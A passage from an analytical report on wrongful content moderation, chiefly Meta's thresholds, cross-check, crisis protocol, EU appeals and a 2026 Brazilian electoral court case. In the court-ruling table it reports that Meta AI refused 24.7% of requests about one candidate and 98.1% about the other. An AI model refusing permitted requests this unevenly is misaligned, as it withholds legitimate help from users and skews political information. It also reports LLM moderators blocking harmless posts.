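Spam makes the figures hard to compare over time. Meta's estimate for December 2024 left out its action against large-scale spam attacks. Meta compared its US figures for early 2025 with that estimate but did not say whether it had left out the same action there. The worldwide figures from late 2025 almost certainly include spam, because Meta uses it as an example when explaining the calculation. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* also reports more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook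 for the third quarter of 2025. If these were fewer than one in ten removals, Facebook must have removed at least 365 million items, and only spam reaches that scale. So the apparent improvement from 10–20% to 9% may partly reflect a different mix of removals.

Spam removals are so numerous that they can also hide errors in smaller categories when a platform reports only its overall precision. In a hypothetical example, a platform removes 300 million items as spam with 92% precision and 10 million for incitement with 60% precision. Its overall precision is 91%, the figure Meta reports for Facebook, even though four in ten incitement removals are wrong. Meta says it measures precision separately for different types of violation before adding up its false positives. If it published those figures, outsiders could see how well it handles political speech and how often it mistakes legitimate posts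 for spam.

The 2025 changes were not a general retreat from fighting spam. Meta's spam removals fell from 436 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025, but on Instagram they rose in early 2025 after the company adjusted its detection technology. Over the same year, the number of fake accounts Meta acted against rose from 631 million to 1 billion, though that may reflect more attempts to create them. An organiser whose account looks fake may therefore have gained little from the new thresholds. Meta's automated systems suspended No Kings 21 months after the announcement.

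### More harmful content

At the end of 2024, violent and graphic content accounted for about 0.065% of views on Facebook. By the second quarter of 2026, that share had roughly tripled. Higher thresholds do not explain the whole increase. Meta says its efforts to reduce mistakes contributed in the first half of 2025, but it attributes the rise in the third quarter largely to changes in how reviewers labelled the samples, and the rise in 2026 to real-world events. Meta also planned to start using AI to measure prevalence in 2026, which could shift the figures again. Some of the additional violent content may be footage like the Al-Shifa user's, which the rules allow behind a warning screen.

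Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose only slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta attributed the rise to a spike in March. But *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports that Meta denied a similar charge. The two sets of figures don't necessarily conflict. Meta's figure is a share of views, so a comment that few people see adds little to it. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, so some comments that a campaigner counts as hateful no longer break them.

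### YouTube in 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic provides an earlier test, with better data on reversals. In March 2020 YouTube sent many of its reviewers home and let its software remove more videos without human review, knowing that this would cause more mistakes. It removed about 11.4 million videos from April to June, up from 6.1 million in the previous quarter, according to Google's transparency data. Appeals roughly doubled to about 325,000, and YouTube reversed about 50% of the appealed removals, up from 25%.

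The number of reinstated videos rose about fourfold while removals less than doubled, which is fairly strong evidence that less human review meant more mistakes. But users appealed fewer than 3% of the 11.4 million removals, so it doesn't follow that half of all removals were wrong. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, and some users whose videos were wrongly removed never do.

### Choosing a threshold for the next crisis

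Platforms have several ways to set thresholds in a crisis, and most of them lack published results.

| Design | Where it has been used | Published evidence on mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| One higher threshold everywhere | Meta from January 2025, along with other changes | Fewer mistakes in the United States. No separate figure for the threshold |
| Different thresholds by region | Meta from October 2023 | None |
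| Emergency thresholds that expire automatically | No known case | None |
| Milder actions at lower scores | Hidden comments and reduced amplification in October 2023 | None comparing them with removal |

A single threshold is simple to explain and avoids openly treating one population differently, but it doesn't produce equal accuracy. A score of 0.9 may be reliable in English and much less so in Palestinian Arabic. A platform could correct for this by setting regional thresholds from local error rates, which would often mean requiring a higher score where the classifier is weak. In 2023 Meta instead used regional thresholds to hide more comments. Both uses are sometimes defensible, but a platform that lowers a regional threshold should be able to show how many legitimate posts it expects to suppress.

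Automatic expiry would address the problem that the Board found on 11 December. For example, an emergency setting might last 14 days unless a named manager renewed it on the basis of new error figures. Meta told the UN experts that it tries to keep such measures "time limited", but a default end date would be a stronger limit than that intention. However, a setting could lapse just before a new attack, and hateful posts would then get through until somebody noticed. Expiry would also achieve nothing if renewal became a formality. The Board has asked Meta to take the more modest step of announcing when exceptions to its rules will expire, and Meta has partly done so.

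Milder actions seem the most promising option when software is unsure whether a post breaks the rules. A platform might delete a post at 95% certainty, put a warning screen on it at 70% and take no action below that. The Al-Shifa video would then have stayed visible to any adult who chose to watch it. According to the Board, Meta's software didn't appear to be set up to add a warning screen instead of deleting a post when the caption condemned the violence. The Board also objected to Meta excluding posts with warning screens from recommendations, since users can't choose to watch a video they are never shown.

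A platform may treat a mild penalty as harmless and apply it to far more people. Hiding 100,000 legitimate comments could damage a protest more than deleting 1,000, and the people affected would be less likely to notice or appeal. Meta's published false-positive count covers only removals, so if Meta hid posts instead of deleting them, its record could look better even if more legitimate speech was hidden.

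## Extra review for crises and sudden surges

A platform can add checks where mistakes are most likely or most harmful, without changing the confidence thresholds that apply to every post a classifier scores. Surge review is extra checking that starts with a crisis or with an unusual rise in enforcement or appeals. Meta has introduced several kinds of extra review, mostly on the Oversight Board's recommendation, and a Brazilian court ordered another in October 2026. Most of them sound sensible, but there is very little evidence on whether they reduce wrongful removals.

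### The Colombian police cartoon

Meta put the Colombian cartoon about police violence in a matching bank after a reviewer wrongly judged that it broke the rules. According to the Board's 2022 decision, 215 people appealed its removal and 98% of them succeeded, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took the case.

By counting successful appeals, Meta could have found the bad entry much sooner, with less than a tenth of the appeals it received. Suppose half of all appeals normally succeed, which is probably generous. If the cartoon were like any other removed image, the chance of at least 19 of its first 20 appeals succeeding would be about one in 50,000.

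The Oversight Board urged Meta to reassess banked images that people often appeal successfully, and to delete the harmless ones quickly. The Board's review of its first five years, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, says Meta set up a team to manage the banks better and added "spike" detection, which helps it notice when a bank is matching a large volume of harmless content. The review gives figures for several other reforms but none for this one. Meta does not appear to have published how many bad entries spike detection has caught, or how long they now stay in the banks.

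A rise in matches alone doesn't show whether the removals are mistaken, because copies of a protest cartoon and copies of a hostage video can both spread within hours. Moderators can tell the two apart from successful appeals, but these come later, and only if users learn of the removal, can appeal and get a real review. It might be better to have a reviewer who knows the language check the banked image whenever matches rise sharply. This would take little reviewer time, because one judgement would settle thousands of cases, and the software could keep blocking the hostage video in the meantime.

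### "Marg bar Khamenei"

Extra review doesn't help if the reviewers' instructions are wrong. In July 2022 a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in which his beard formed a fist around a chained woman in a hijab. The caption included the slogan "marg bar Khamenei". This literally means "death to Khamenei", but Iranian protesters often use it to mean "down with Khamenei". Another user reported the post, and a human reviewer removed it as a threat. The resulting strike stopped the author from creating any content for seven days and from posting or commenting in groups for 30. Meta told the author only about the seven-day restriction.

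The user had posted the cartoon days before Iran's National Day of Hijab and Chastity, a government celebration around which critics often organise protests. Meta restored the post more than a month after it appeared, once the Oversight Board had selected the case. By then the day had passed and both restrictions had expired. The Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) concludes that Meta should have expected to remove too many protest posts as the day approached, and should have prepared its reviewers.

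The reviewer had followed Meta's internal guidance, so the Board did not class the removal as an enforcement error. A second reviewer with the same guidance would probably have removed the post too. Meta restored the post under its newsworthiness allowance, an exception for rule-breaking posts that are in the public interest. But it had used the allowance only 68 times worldwide in the year to June 2022, too rarely to protect posts repeating a slogan that crowds were chanting.

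The Board instead asked Meta to tell its reviewers that the slogan was acceptable in the context of protests in Iran, and to reverse the penalties for earlier removals. Meta agreed. The Board kept its advice narrow because "death to" is sometimes a real threat. It said it would treat "marg bar Salman Rushdie" differently, for example, because of the fatwa against the novelist and recent attempts on his life.

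### What the 29% increase measures

The Board then tried to measure the effect, which is unusual in this field. It used CrowdTangle, a Meta research tool for tracking public posts, to count posts containing the slogan from the same pages, groups and accounts before its decision and after Meta changed its guidance. On Instagram the number rose by 29%. Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests* (2025) adds that chance could not explain the rise, and that the Board found no statistically significant difference on Facebook.

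Comparing the same accounts ensures that a rise in the total doesn't come from more Iranian activists joining Instagram between the two counts. But the comparison doesn't account for the effect of events. In September 2022, Jina Mahsa Amini died in custody after the morality police arrested her for wearing an "improper" hijab, and mass protests followed. People presumably used the slogan more in some weeks than in others. A test of statistical significance can show that a rise is unlikely to be random noise, but not that the new guidance caused it.

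The 29% is an increase in visible posts with the slogan, not an error rate. If the accounts had 1,000 such posts before the change, they would have had 1,290 after it.

| What users did | What the rise would mean |
|---|---|
| Wrote 1,290 posts in each period | If Meta removed none after the change, it had removed 290 before it, or 22% |
| Wrote 1,000 posts before and 1,290 after | Meta may have removed none in either period |
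| Wrote 2,000 posts before and 1,290 after | Meta had removed 1,000 before the change, or 50% |

The Board couldn't choose between these possibilities without knowing how many posts Meta removed, which a count of visible posts can't show. In the second row, the guidance could still have helped people who had avoided the slogan for fear of a strike and felt free to use it afterwards, even though Meta had never removed their posts.

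The Facebook result is puzzling because the disputed post was in a Facebook group. Perhaps there were too few of these posts on Facebook to detect a difference, or perhaps something other than the guidance caused the rise on Instagram.

The Board found a similar increase after another rule change. The Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", had led to more removals under Meta's rules than any other word, because Meta treated it as praise when it appeared near the name of a banned person or group. After Meta adopted most of the Board's recommendations on the word, the daily number of posts that contained it and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. The two increases together are better evidence than either alone, although this comparison has the same weaknesses as the Iranian one and covers only widely seen posts.

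Researchers may find it harder to repeat this kind of study because Meta has replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library. The Board asked for a survey showing that at least 75% of researchers could reasonably continue their work with the new tool. In its progress report for the second half of 2025, Meta described improvements to the library, called the recommendation partially implemented and said it would provide no further updates.

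### Cross-check

Under its cross-check programme, Meta carries out additional review before acting against listed accounts or high-impact posts. When Meta identifies a violation by a listed account, the post stays up while more people review it. This should catch mistakes before they do any damage, but it also keeps posts that do break the rules visible for longer.

The Board examined the programme after a Facebook whistleblower made it public. It found that rule-breaking posts from listed users stayed up for days, while they were spreading fastest, and that backlogs could keep them up for weeks or months. Ordinary users had no such protection. Meta admitted that "a lack of governance" had allowed some users to escape enforcement altogether.

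The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta changed how it compiles and audits the list and worked on the backlog. Meta reported that resolution time for 90% of the review tasks created in the first half of 2023 was 96% lower than in the second half of 2022. A cut of that size would reduce a five-day wait to about five hours. But the figure doesn't show how long reviews took before the cut, and it excludes the other 10% of tasks, which may include the ones that took months.

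It also doesn't measure how many wrongful removals cross-check prevents, which is what matters to protesters. Faster decisions on listed accounts mainly reduce the time that rule-breaking posts stay up, and the Board says that potentially violating posts did get substantially fewer views. Meta could show how often cross-check prevents wrongful removals by publishing the share of cross-check reviews in which reviewers decided that the original finding was wrong.

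A less well-known change to Meta's software provides more relevant evidence. After the Board pointed out in 2021 that Meta was wrongly removing posts that raised awareness of breast cancer, Meta deployed a classifier to recognise such posts. Over 28 days in 2023, it sent an additional 1,000 of them to human reviewers. Meta would otherwise have removed these posts without human review, whether or not their authors were famous. The Board does not report how many the reviewers kept up, so the figure still doesn't show how many mistakes the change prevented.

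### Who gets on the list

The No Kings coalition was not on the cross-check list when Meta suspended its account during a national day of protest. In a statement three days later, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) said it was unclear why the coalition was not listed, since Meta can designate important civic groups so that a person reviews serious decisions about them before they take effect. The co-chairs also complained that Meta publishes counts of its activity, such as the number of accounts removed, but no measure of how well its election enforcement works.

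The Board had asked for such measures after Brazil's 2022 election. In June 2025 Meta confirmed that it had developed a framework with eight "pillars", including risk management and cooperation with outside groups. In its five-year review, the Board called this a positive step but said it had not yet seen the framework in use or been able to assess it.

The complaint about No Kings is fair, because the date was public and Meta had plenty of time to list the coalition. Waiting for a reviewer would also have been fairly safe. If a hostile program had been using the account to copy data, it might have copied more during the review. A similar delay is much more dangerous when someone has posted a credible threat or a private sexual image. Review before action therefore suits suspected spam from known groups better than it suits the most harmful content.

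New movements are harder to protect. Most of the students who began organising after Amini's death had not been organisers before, so nobody could have listed them in advance. Cross-check also covers viral posts, which could protect a famous video from a small account, but it would do less for someone with 300 followers who runs a neighbourhood group.

Civil society organisations could nominate accounts at short notice, but they would probably nominate the groups they already know. Some organisers would also reasonably rather risk a wrongful suspension than be on a list.

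A platform could trigger the extra review with an event instead of keeping a list. For example, if suspensions among accounts using one hashtag rose to ten times their usual rate, the software could stop suspending those accounts and limit how fast they could post until a person had checked a random sample. This would protect people no one at the platform had heard of. Spammers using the hashtag would get the same lenient treatment, so the limit would have to be low enough to make spamming unprofitable. There seems to be no published test of this design.

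### The Crisis Policy Protocol

Meta created its Crisis Policy Protocol in August 2022, after the Board recommended one in its decision on Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook. The protocol sets criteria for identifying high-risk situations. When a situation meets them, Meta can activate the protocol, which gives its staff more tools for making quick decisions. The protocol is meant to intensify moderation in a crisis while applying the rules consistently across countries.

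The Board expects the protocol to help Meta act faster against posts that could cause imminent harm and to prevent mistaken removals of information in the public interest. These aims can conflict because more intensive moderation usually removes more posts. Under its emergency thresholds in October 2023, Meta also acted on weaker evidence.

The main criticism of the protocol so far is that Meta used it too late. On 29 July 2024, a knife attack killed three girls in Southport. Riots broke out in Britain the next day, as false claims spread online that the attacker was a Muslim migrant. In its 2025 decision on three posts supporting the riots, the Board found that Meta had not designated the UK a high-risk location until 6 August. All three posts were already online by then, and Meta had wrongly left them up.

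The UK cases were false negatives, so they show that a slow protocol can let incitement spread, but not that a faster one would protect peaceful protesters. Someone organising a counter-demonstration would name the same towns and streets as the rioters, and might quote their slogans to condemn them. If Meta had activated the protocol on the first night and made its automated filtering stricter, that person's posts could have been suppressed too.

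The Board has since recommended changes to make activation more responsive. In cases about the UK riots and the conflict in Syria, it also recommended giving reviewers more freedom to consider context in high-risk situations. This is more relevant to false positives than speed is, because a reviewer who is allowed to consider context can tell a quotation from a threat. In the UK case, the Board also asked Meta to compare Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts, with professional fact-checking when false information endangers the public. At the end of 2025, Meta was still assessing whether it could do this.

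Any formal protocol also has a timing problem. If the criteria are strict, Meta will activate it late, and if they are loose, it will be active somewhere almost every week. A seven-day delay is longer than many protests last. The No Kings day of action would have ended before anyone declared a crisis, and arguably it wasn't one. A calendar would be a simpler trigger for scheduled events, such as the No Kings protests and Iran's hijab day. Meta could have arranged for extra reviewers to start on the morning of each event.

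Meta does not appear to have published error rates for periods when the protocol was active. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether or how the protocol affects wrongful removals.

### A two-hour deadline in Brazil

On 23 September 2026, eleven days before the first round of Brazil's presidential election, Meta wrongly disabled the advertising account of President Lula's campaign. Meta told Brazil's Superior Electoral Court that its fraud-detection systems had made an error and that it had restored access in just over an hour, according to Band's *Meta admite falhas e remove perfis irregulares após ação de Lula* (2026).

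The timing is hard to reconcile with other reporting. *Meta restringe anúncios de Lula a 10 dias do 1º turno* (Luiz, 2026) reported on the evening of 24 September that the campaign was asking Meta to reinstate the account within six hours. Meta may have imposed a second restriction or restored access without lifting every limit. The Board's co-chairs said that Meta should have escalated the matter to its expert reviewers.

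Lula's coalition complained to the court that Meta was also limiting the reach of the coalition's posts, to the benefit of Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. On 10 October the judge handling the case, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, gave Meta 48 hours to explain. He noted that only Meta controlled the systems (Richter, 2026, *TSE manda Meta esclarecer restrições a postagens da campanha de Lula*). Meta denied the accusation and said that many of the technical problems had also affected other countries.

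Bellizze then prohibited Meta from restricting the reach of candidates' posts, except where electoral law provides for it, and set a fine of 500,000 reais (about $100,000) a day for disobeying, according to Maia's *Bellizze, do TSE, proíbe Meta de restringir alcance de posts de candidatos* (2026). iG's *Eleições* (2026) reported that a majority of the court had backed an equal-treatment order by 17 October. Meta missed a 72-hour deadline to provide information, according to Correio do Brasil's *TSE exige informações da Meta sobre campanhas eleitorais* (2026). Bellizze gave it another 24 hours and raised the possible fine to a million reais a day.

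On the night of 19 October, Meta told Brazil's electoral court (TSE) that its measures included having people review, within two hours, any automatic restriction or suspension affecting ads from the official campaigns' accounts (Pontes, 2026, *Ao TSE, Meta nega tratamento desigual entre candidaturas presidenciais*). EconoTimes (2026) reported that the court had required this review and that the rule applied to both candidates.

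The promise covered only the advertising accounts of two presidential campaigns, which Meta could easily identify, and not ordinary posts or supporters' accounts. If Meta really did fix the September error in just over an hour, it was already faster than the two-hour limit it later promised. The limit would mainly have helped if the next mistake had taken longer to correct.

### The court's ruling

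The run-off took place on 25 October. On 10 November the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais, about $1.5 million. Bellizze assesses 17 orders in TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), and the table gives the most relevant ones.

| What the court ordered | What it found |
|---|---|
| Reverse the wrongful restrictions on the Lula campaign's advertising account | Done |
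| Deliver the promotion that the campaign had paid for and not received | Done, with no outstanding delivery identified |
| Have people review automatic restrictions on the campaigns' advertising accounts, and report those restrictions | Partly done |
| Stop reducing the reach of political posts about either candidate, except where the law allows it | Partly done. Meta relied on general statements that it treated both sides equally |
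| Apply the same standard to both candidates in Meta AI, the company's chatbot | Partly done. Before Meta corrected it, the tool had refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% about the other |
| Report within 48 hours on the steps taken | Not done |

The finding on human review is the most important one here, but it covers only compliance and can't show whether the deadline reduced mistakes. The court's summary doesn't say how many restrictions people reviewed, how many they reviewed within two hours, or how many they reversed. The court also relied on documents, some of them confidential, without a technical inspection of Meta's systems.

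The TSE fined Meta for complying late and incompletely and for a lack of transparency. Meta had supplied some of its information in a foreign language, in aggregate figures or in general statements. The fine of 7.5 million reais covers three days at 500,000 reais a day and six days at 1 million. *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas* (Macia, 2026) reports that Bellizze rejected a separate penalty for disrespecting the court.

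The court did not find that Meta had intended to favour a candidate. It said such a finding would require strong proof, which this fast and limited procedure could not provide. Meta calls the accusations false and unfounded. Richter (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições*, reported that the court would continue to investigate possible favouritism, with no date for a final judgement. But the ruling partly upholds the coalition's complaint and seems to decide all of it, so any further inquiry may need a separate case.

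Like Brazil's electoral prosecutors, Lula's lawyer, Angelo Longo Ferraro, argued that Meta's errors were one-sided. Meta had earlier relied on a remark by Bellizze that electoral law guarantees equal rules, not equal results. A review deadline meets that standard if it applies to both campaigns, even if the software wrongly restricts one of them five times as often. Each review record would show which campaign's account Meta had restricted and whether the reviewer reversed the decision, so the records could reveal such a difference, although the totals for two campaigns would be small.

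The same case included complaints that Meta had done too little. The coalition identified a suspected network of 255 fake profiles. Meta examined the 35 it could identify in the material and disabled seven. Four others were already unavailable. If an election court punished only wrongful restrictions, a platform would have a reason to leave such accounts alone.

### Ranking the designs

None of these designs has been tested in a controlled trial, so the ranking below compares fairly weak evidence. Measured effects on users' posts rank highest, followed by figures on review, then evidence only that a measure exists.

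| Rank | Design | What triggers it | Best published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New guidance for a protest slogan | A known protest, or a Board decision | 29% more posts with the slogan on Instagram. No significant change on Facebook |
| 2 | Review before action | A listed account, a viral post or a protected type of post | 1,000 extra breast cancer posts sent to reviewers in 28 days. Cross-check decisions 96% faster for 90% of tasks |
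| 3 | A deadline for human review | An automatic restriction on a campaign's advertising account | A court's finding that Meta only partly complied |
| 4 | Spike detection in matching banks | A large volume of wrongful matches | Meta introduced it. No published result |
| 5 | Crisis protocol | Meta's criteria for a high-risk situation | No published result on wrongful removals. Late use in the UK |

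Spike detection is probably the best design for a platform to try next, even though it ranks fourth. The cartoon case shows the kind of mistake it needs to catch, platforms already collect the appeal results, and correcting one entry can protect everyone who shares the image. New guidance is supported by the best evidence, but it works only after someone notices that reviewers are misreading a slogan. In the Iranian case, the guidance came months after the protests began.

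A platform could get much better evidence from a single large protest. On the day, it could take 2,000 accounts that its spam software had flagged for suspension and divide them at random into two equal groups. It would suspend the first group immediately, as it does now, so nobody in that group would be treated worse than usual. It would leave the second group active until a person had reviewed the accounts. A separate team that knew the language could later judge all 2,000 accounts. The platform would then know how many genuine users had lost their accounts in each group, for how long, and how much spam the second group had sent while awaiting review.

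## Whether appeals correct the errors in time

Extra review can catch a mistake before it does any harm, but an appeal begins only after the platform has acted. A successful appeal can restore a post, cancel a strike, or return an account with its archive and followers, but people who looked for the post while it was missing won't have seen it when they needed it. If Instagram removes a message about a march's new meeting point at noon and restores it at six, after the march has ended, the message is too late to direct anyone there.

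Suppose attention to a protest post halves every six hours. (This half-life is invented, and real posts vary widely.) If the platform removes the post as soon as it appears and restores it *t* hours later, then:

**share of the audience lost = 1 − 2^(−t/6)**

| Time offline | Removed immediately | Removed after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 16% | 4% |
| 24 hours | 94% | 23% |
| Twelve days | Nearly all | 25% |

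Meta hid the No Kings page for about ninety minutes. The last column shows smaller losses because three-quarters of the audience has already seen the post by the time it disappears. With a half-life of 24 hours instead of six, a post would lose half its audience if it were offline for a day, but it would still lose nearly all of it over twelve days. The formula assumes that a restored post gets the same attention it would have had at that point if it had never been removed. In practice it might get less, if the platform recommends posts that are already popular, or more, if the removal becomes news.

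How much a late restoration helps depends on what was taken down. An announcement of a march is useless once the march has started, but footage of police violence may still matter in court years later. An organiser who recovers a suspended account after a week loses contact with followers for that week, but can reach them again before the next event.

### What the appeal figures measure

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users in the EU appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) gives more detail for the first half of 2025 in the EU.

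| Instagram's action | Number | Appeals | Reversed after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed content, all policies | 14.3 million | 1.49 million | 559,000 (37% of appeals) |
| Removed as spam | 6.8 million | 289,000 | 65,000 (22%) |
| Removed under the dangerous organisations policy | 395,000 | 55,000 | 29,000 (52%) |
| Removed as violence or incitement | 796,000 | 107,000 | 20,000 (19%) |
| Disabled accounts | 43.7 million | 11.9 million | 4.6 million (39%) |

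The percentages are approximate, because some appeals and restorations concern actions from an earlier period.

As with YouTube's reversals in 2020, these rates describe only the decisions that users appealed. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and 100 of the removals are mistakes. If 40 users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, along with 20 whose posts were rightly removed, accurate reviewers will reverse 40 of the 60 decisions, or 67%, although only 10% of all the removals were wrong. The platform won't restore the other 60 wrongly removed posts, because those users didn't appeal.

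Treating every unappealed removal as correct would be just as misleading. Users appealed only about 4% of Instagram's spam removals, and Instagram restored about 1% of all the removed content. If the people who didn't appeal were wronged as often as those who did, the error rate would be 22%. The real rate is probably between 1% and 22%. The 289,000 appeals show that many EU users could contest a spam label in 2025. A year earlier, The Markup's test accounts could not do so through the normal review process.

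The account figures are more worrying. Instagram restored more than one in ten of all disabled accounts after an appeal, even though users did not appeal nearly three-quarters of the bans. Meta cautions that some restorations do not reflect errors, and many of the disabled accounts were surely fake. But Meta's published precision figure does not count any wrongful bans.

People rarely appeal penalties they can't see. In those six months, Instagram reduced the reach of about three million items in the EU, excluding fact-checked posts, and received fewer than 800 complaints. It demoted 17,497 posts as violence or incitement and received two complaints about those demotions. It is much more likely that almost nobody knew about these decisions than that almost everyone was content with them.

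Restoration rates also vary by language. Instagram later restored 22% of the Danish content that its software had acted against, and 21% of the Dutch, but only about 6% of the Spanish and 7% of the English. The software may make more mistakes in smaller languages, or Danish and Dutch speakers may be more likely to appeal.

Meta's median time for deciding an appeal on Facebook or Instagram was 0.9 hours, or 54 minutes. With the invented half-life, a new post would lose 10% of its audience by the time of the decision if the author appealed at once, and 36% if the author was at a march and appealed three hours later. Meta doesn't publish how long the slowest decisions took. A short wait can also be a bad sign. People whose accounts had been disabled told the Oversight Board that their appeals were rejected almost instantly.

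### Europe's outside appeal bodies

A platform must give users in the EU reasons for a restriction and tell them how to contest it. Users can complain to the platform for free. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise the platform's decision on the complaint, which can't be made by automation alone. Users can also go to court or to one of nine certified settlement bodies that are independent of the platforms. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that settlement usually costs the user little or nothing. The bodies can't force a platform to comply, but platforms must engage with them in good faith.

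Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, has the largest published caseload. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, about 12,400 of them eligible. The centre issued about 10,200 decisions, after an average of 65 days. Even if attention to a post halved only once a week, a post that was down for 65 days would lose more than 99% of its audience.

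In 72% of those decisions, the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. When the centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Most of these cases came from people who wanted a harmful post taken down, so 59% is not the rate of wrongful removal. In the nearly 600 cases about removed posts, the centre disagreed with the platform 52% of the time.

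Suspended users fared worst. More than 5,000 of their disputes were eligible, but the centre received enough material to review fewer than 150, and it sided with the user in about a third of those. It asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, and platforms sometimes reply that they can't find it. An account suspended for exceeding a rate limit may have no such post, because the supposed offence was posting too fast. The procedure therefore seems poorly suited to correcting mistaken suspensions based on behaviour, which affect protest organisers. A late decision would still help in these cases, because a restored account stays useful longer than a restored post.

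A default decision may change nothing for the user. Appeals Centre Europe says platforms don't consistently report whether they have carried out its decisions, and that frustrated users write to it every week. Platforms do carry out some decisions. A Romanian user whose account TikTok had suspended for hate speech submitted a dispute in March 2025. TikTok supplied the post in May, the centre found nothing hateful in it, and TikTok implemented the decision.

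User Rights, a settlement body in Berlin, tracks what platforms do next. Eder, Russo and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for User Rights, report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that the body found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025. Missing content inflates this number too. In disputes over restricted content that the platform was supposed to supply, User Rights decided 66% without the necessary information, almost always in the user's favor.

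TikTok's final handling of the content matched the outcome at User Rights in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Users got what they had asked for in 69% of TikTok cases and fewer than 7% of Meta cases. The same law applied to both companies, so the gap suggests that Meta could do much better, although the two companies' caseloads may also differ.

The first step of User Rights' procedure could help before a protest is over. User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. Platforms corrected their decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases, but the share was above half at one platform and around 2% at another.

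Many users never appeal. Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks the removal of reproductive health content, says in The Capitol Forum's *EU Rules Aimed to Help Users Fight Platform Censorship* (2026) that most people don't know the EU law exists. Athena Lamnisos, chief executive of the cancer charity The Eve Appeal, called legal recourse "time-consuming and potentially expensive" for a small organisation that has to collect its own evidence.

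### Knowing someone at the company

Some users get a proper review by finding a platform employee. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights organisation, collected nearly 100 examples of platforms taking down abortion-related content. Pinsof (2025) reported for the EFF that almost none of the posts broke the platforms' stated rules. Most of these removals were unrelated to bursts of activity, but the users had to rely on the same appeal systems as a protester would.

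Red River Women's Clinic in Minnesota tried to advertise a Facebook post explaining that it offered medication abortion, and Meta suspended its account. Alajaji (2025) reports that the clinic won its first appeal, but Meta soon suspended the page again. Further appeals and emails went unanswered until a digital rights organisation put the clinic in touch with Meta staff, who restored the page and agreed that the post had broken no rule. Legislators were in session during the suspension, and the clinic could not tell its followers about events or ask them to contact their representatives.

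RISE, a reproductive health research centre at Emory University, lost its Instagram account over an educational post about the abortion drug mifepristone. Meta rejected its appeal and restored the account only after the centre found a contact at the company.

The complaints the EFF collected show that Meta's normal process rejected or ignored appeals that its staff later found justified. But a collection of complaints can't show how much a contact at Meta improves a user's chances.

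Public attention can work in the same way. In spring 2026 TikTok removed a video by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, on how to avoid misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok said its automated systems had detected "violent and criminal behaviour", and it rejected the charity's appeal. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) recounts that a staff member could clear the strike by completing a quiz about the rules, but the video stayed down. TikTok reinstated it and blamed a moderation error only after the charity published its complaint.

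A successful appeal doesn't always last, as the clinic found. TikTok restored a factual video by Brenna Miller on appeal, then permanently deleted it a few weeks later without offering another appeal, according to Buckley (2025), also of the EFF. The Capitol Forum reported that Instagram deleted, restored, disabled and again restored the account of Ana Ornelas, a sex educator in Berlin. These reversals suggest that the software sometimes ignores an earlier decision to clear the user. A platform could prevent some repeats by exempting a cleared post from the rule that caught it, unless someone edits the post or new evidence emerges.

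### People, models and the second opinion

An appeal is most useful when the reviewer can notice something the original system missed. At Meta, that reviewer is now often a large language model. Meta planned to raise the models' share of review requests from about half in June 2026 to nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which summarises a Financial Times report. These requests include first reviews as well as appeals. In August, Shopifreaks (2026), an e-commerce newsletter, reported that Meta had cut its EU moderation staff from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900.

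In Meta's tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Even so, wrongly accused users could be no better off. In a hypothetical example, people and models each review 1,000 posts, 200 of which break the rules.

| | Violations caught | Violations missed | Harmless posts wrongly removed | Total errors |
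|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 140 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Models | 154 | 46 | 41 | 87 |

The models in the table match both of Meta's figures but remove one more harmless post than people do. With other starting numbers, they would remove fewer than people. To show whether its own models remove more or fewer, Meta would have to publish wrongful removals separately, preferably for appeals.

Employees told the Financial Times that Meta was introducing the models too quickly. They said the models had blocked or hidden harmless content and that the company lacked adequate measures of performance. Meta rejects the criticism and says it compares each model with its most experienced reviewers before deploying it. Both accounts could be accurate, since a model can do well in general testing but badly on a new slogan.

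Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so the models may also have learned the reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers had spent years treating "marg bar Khamenei" as a death threat, a model could make the same mistake faster. The Oversight Board expects the newer systems to improve moderation in languages with little training data, but warns in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. Protesters use all three, particularly where speaking plainly is dangerous.

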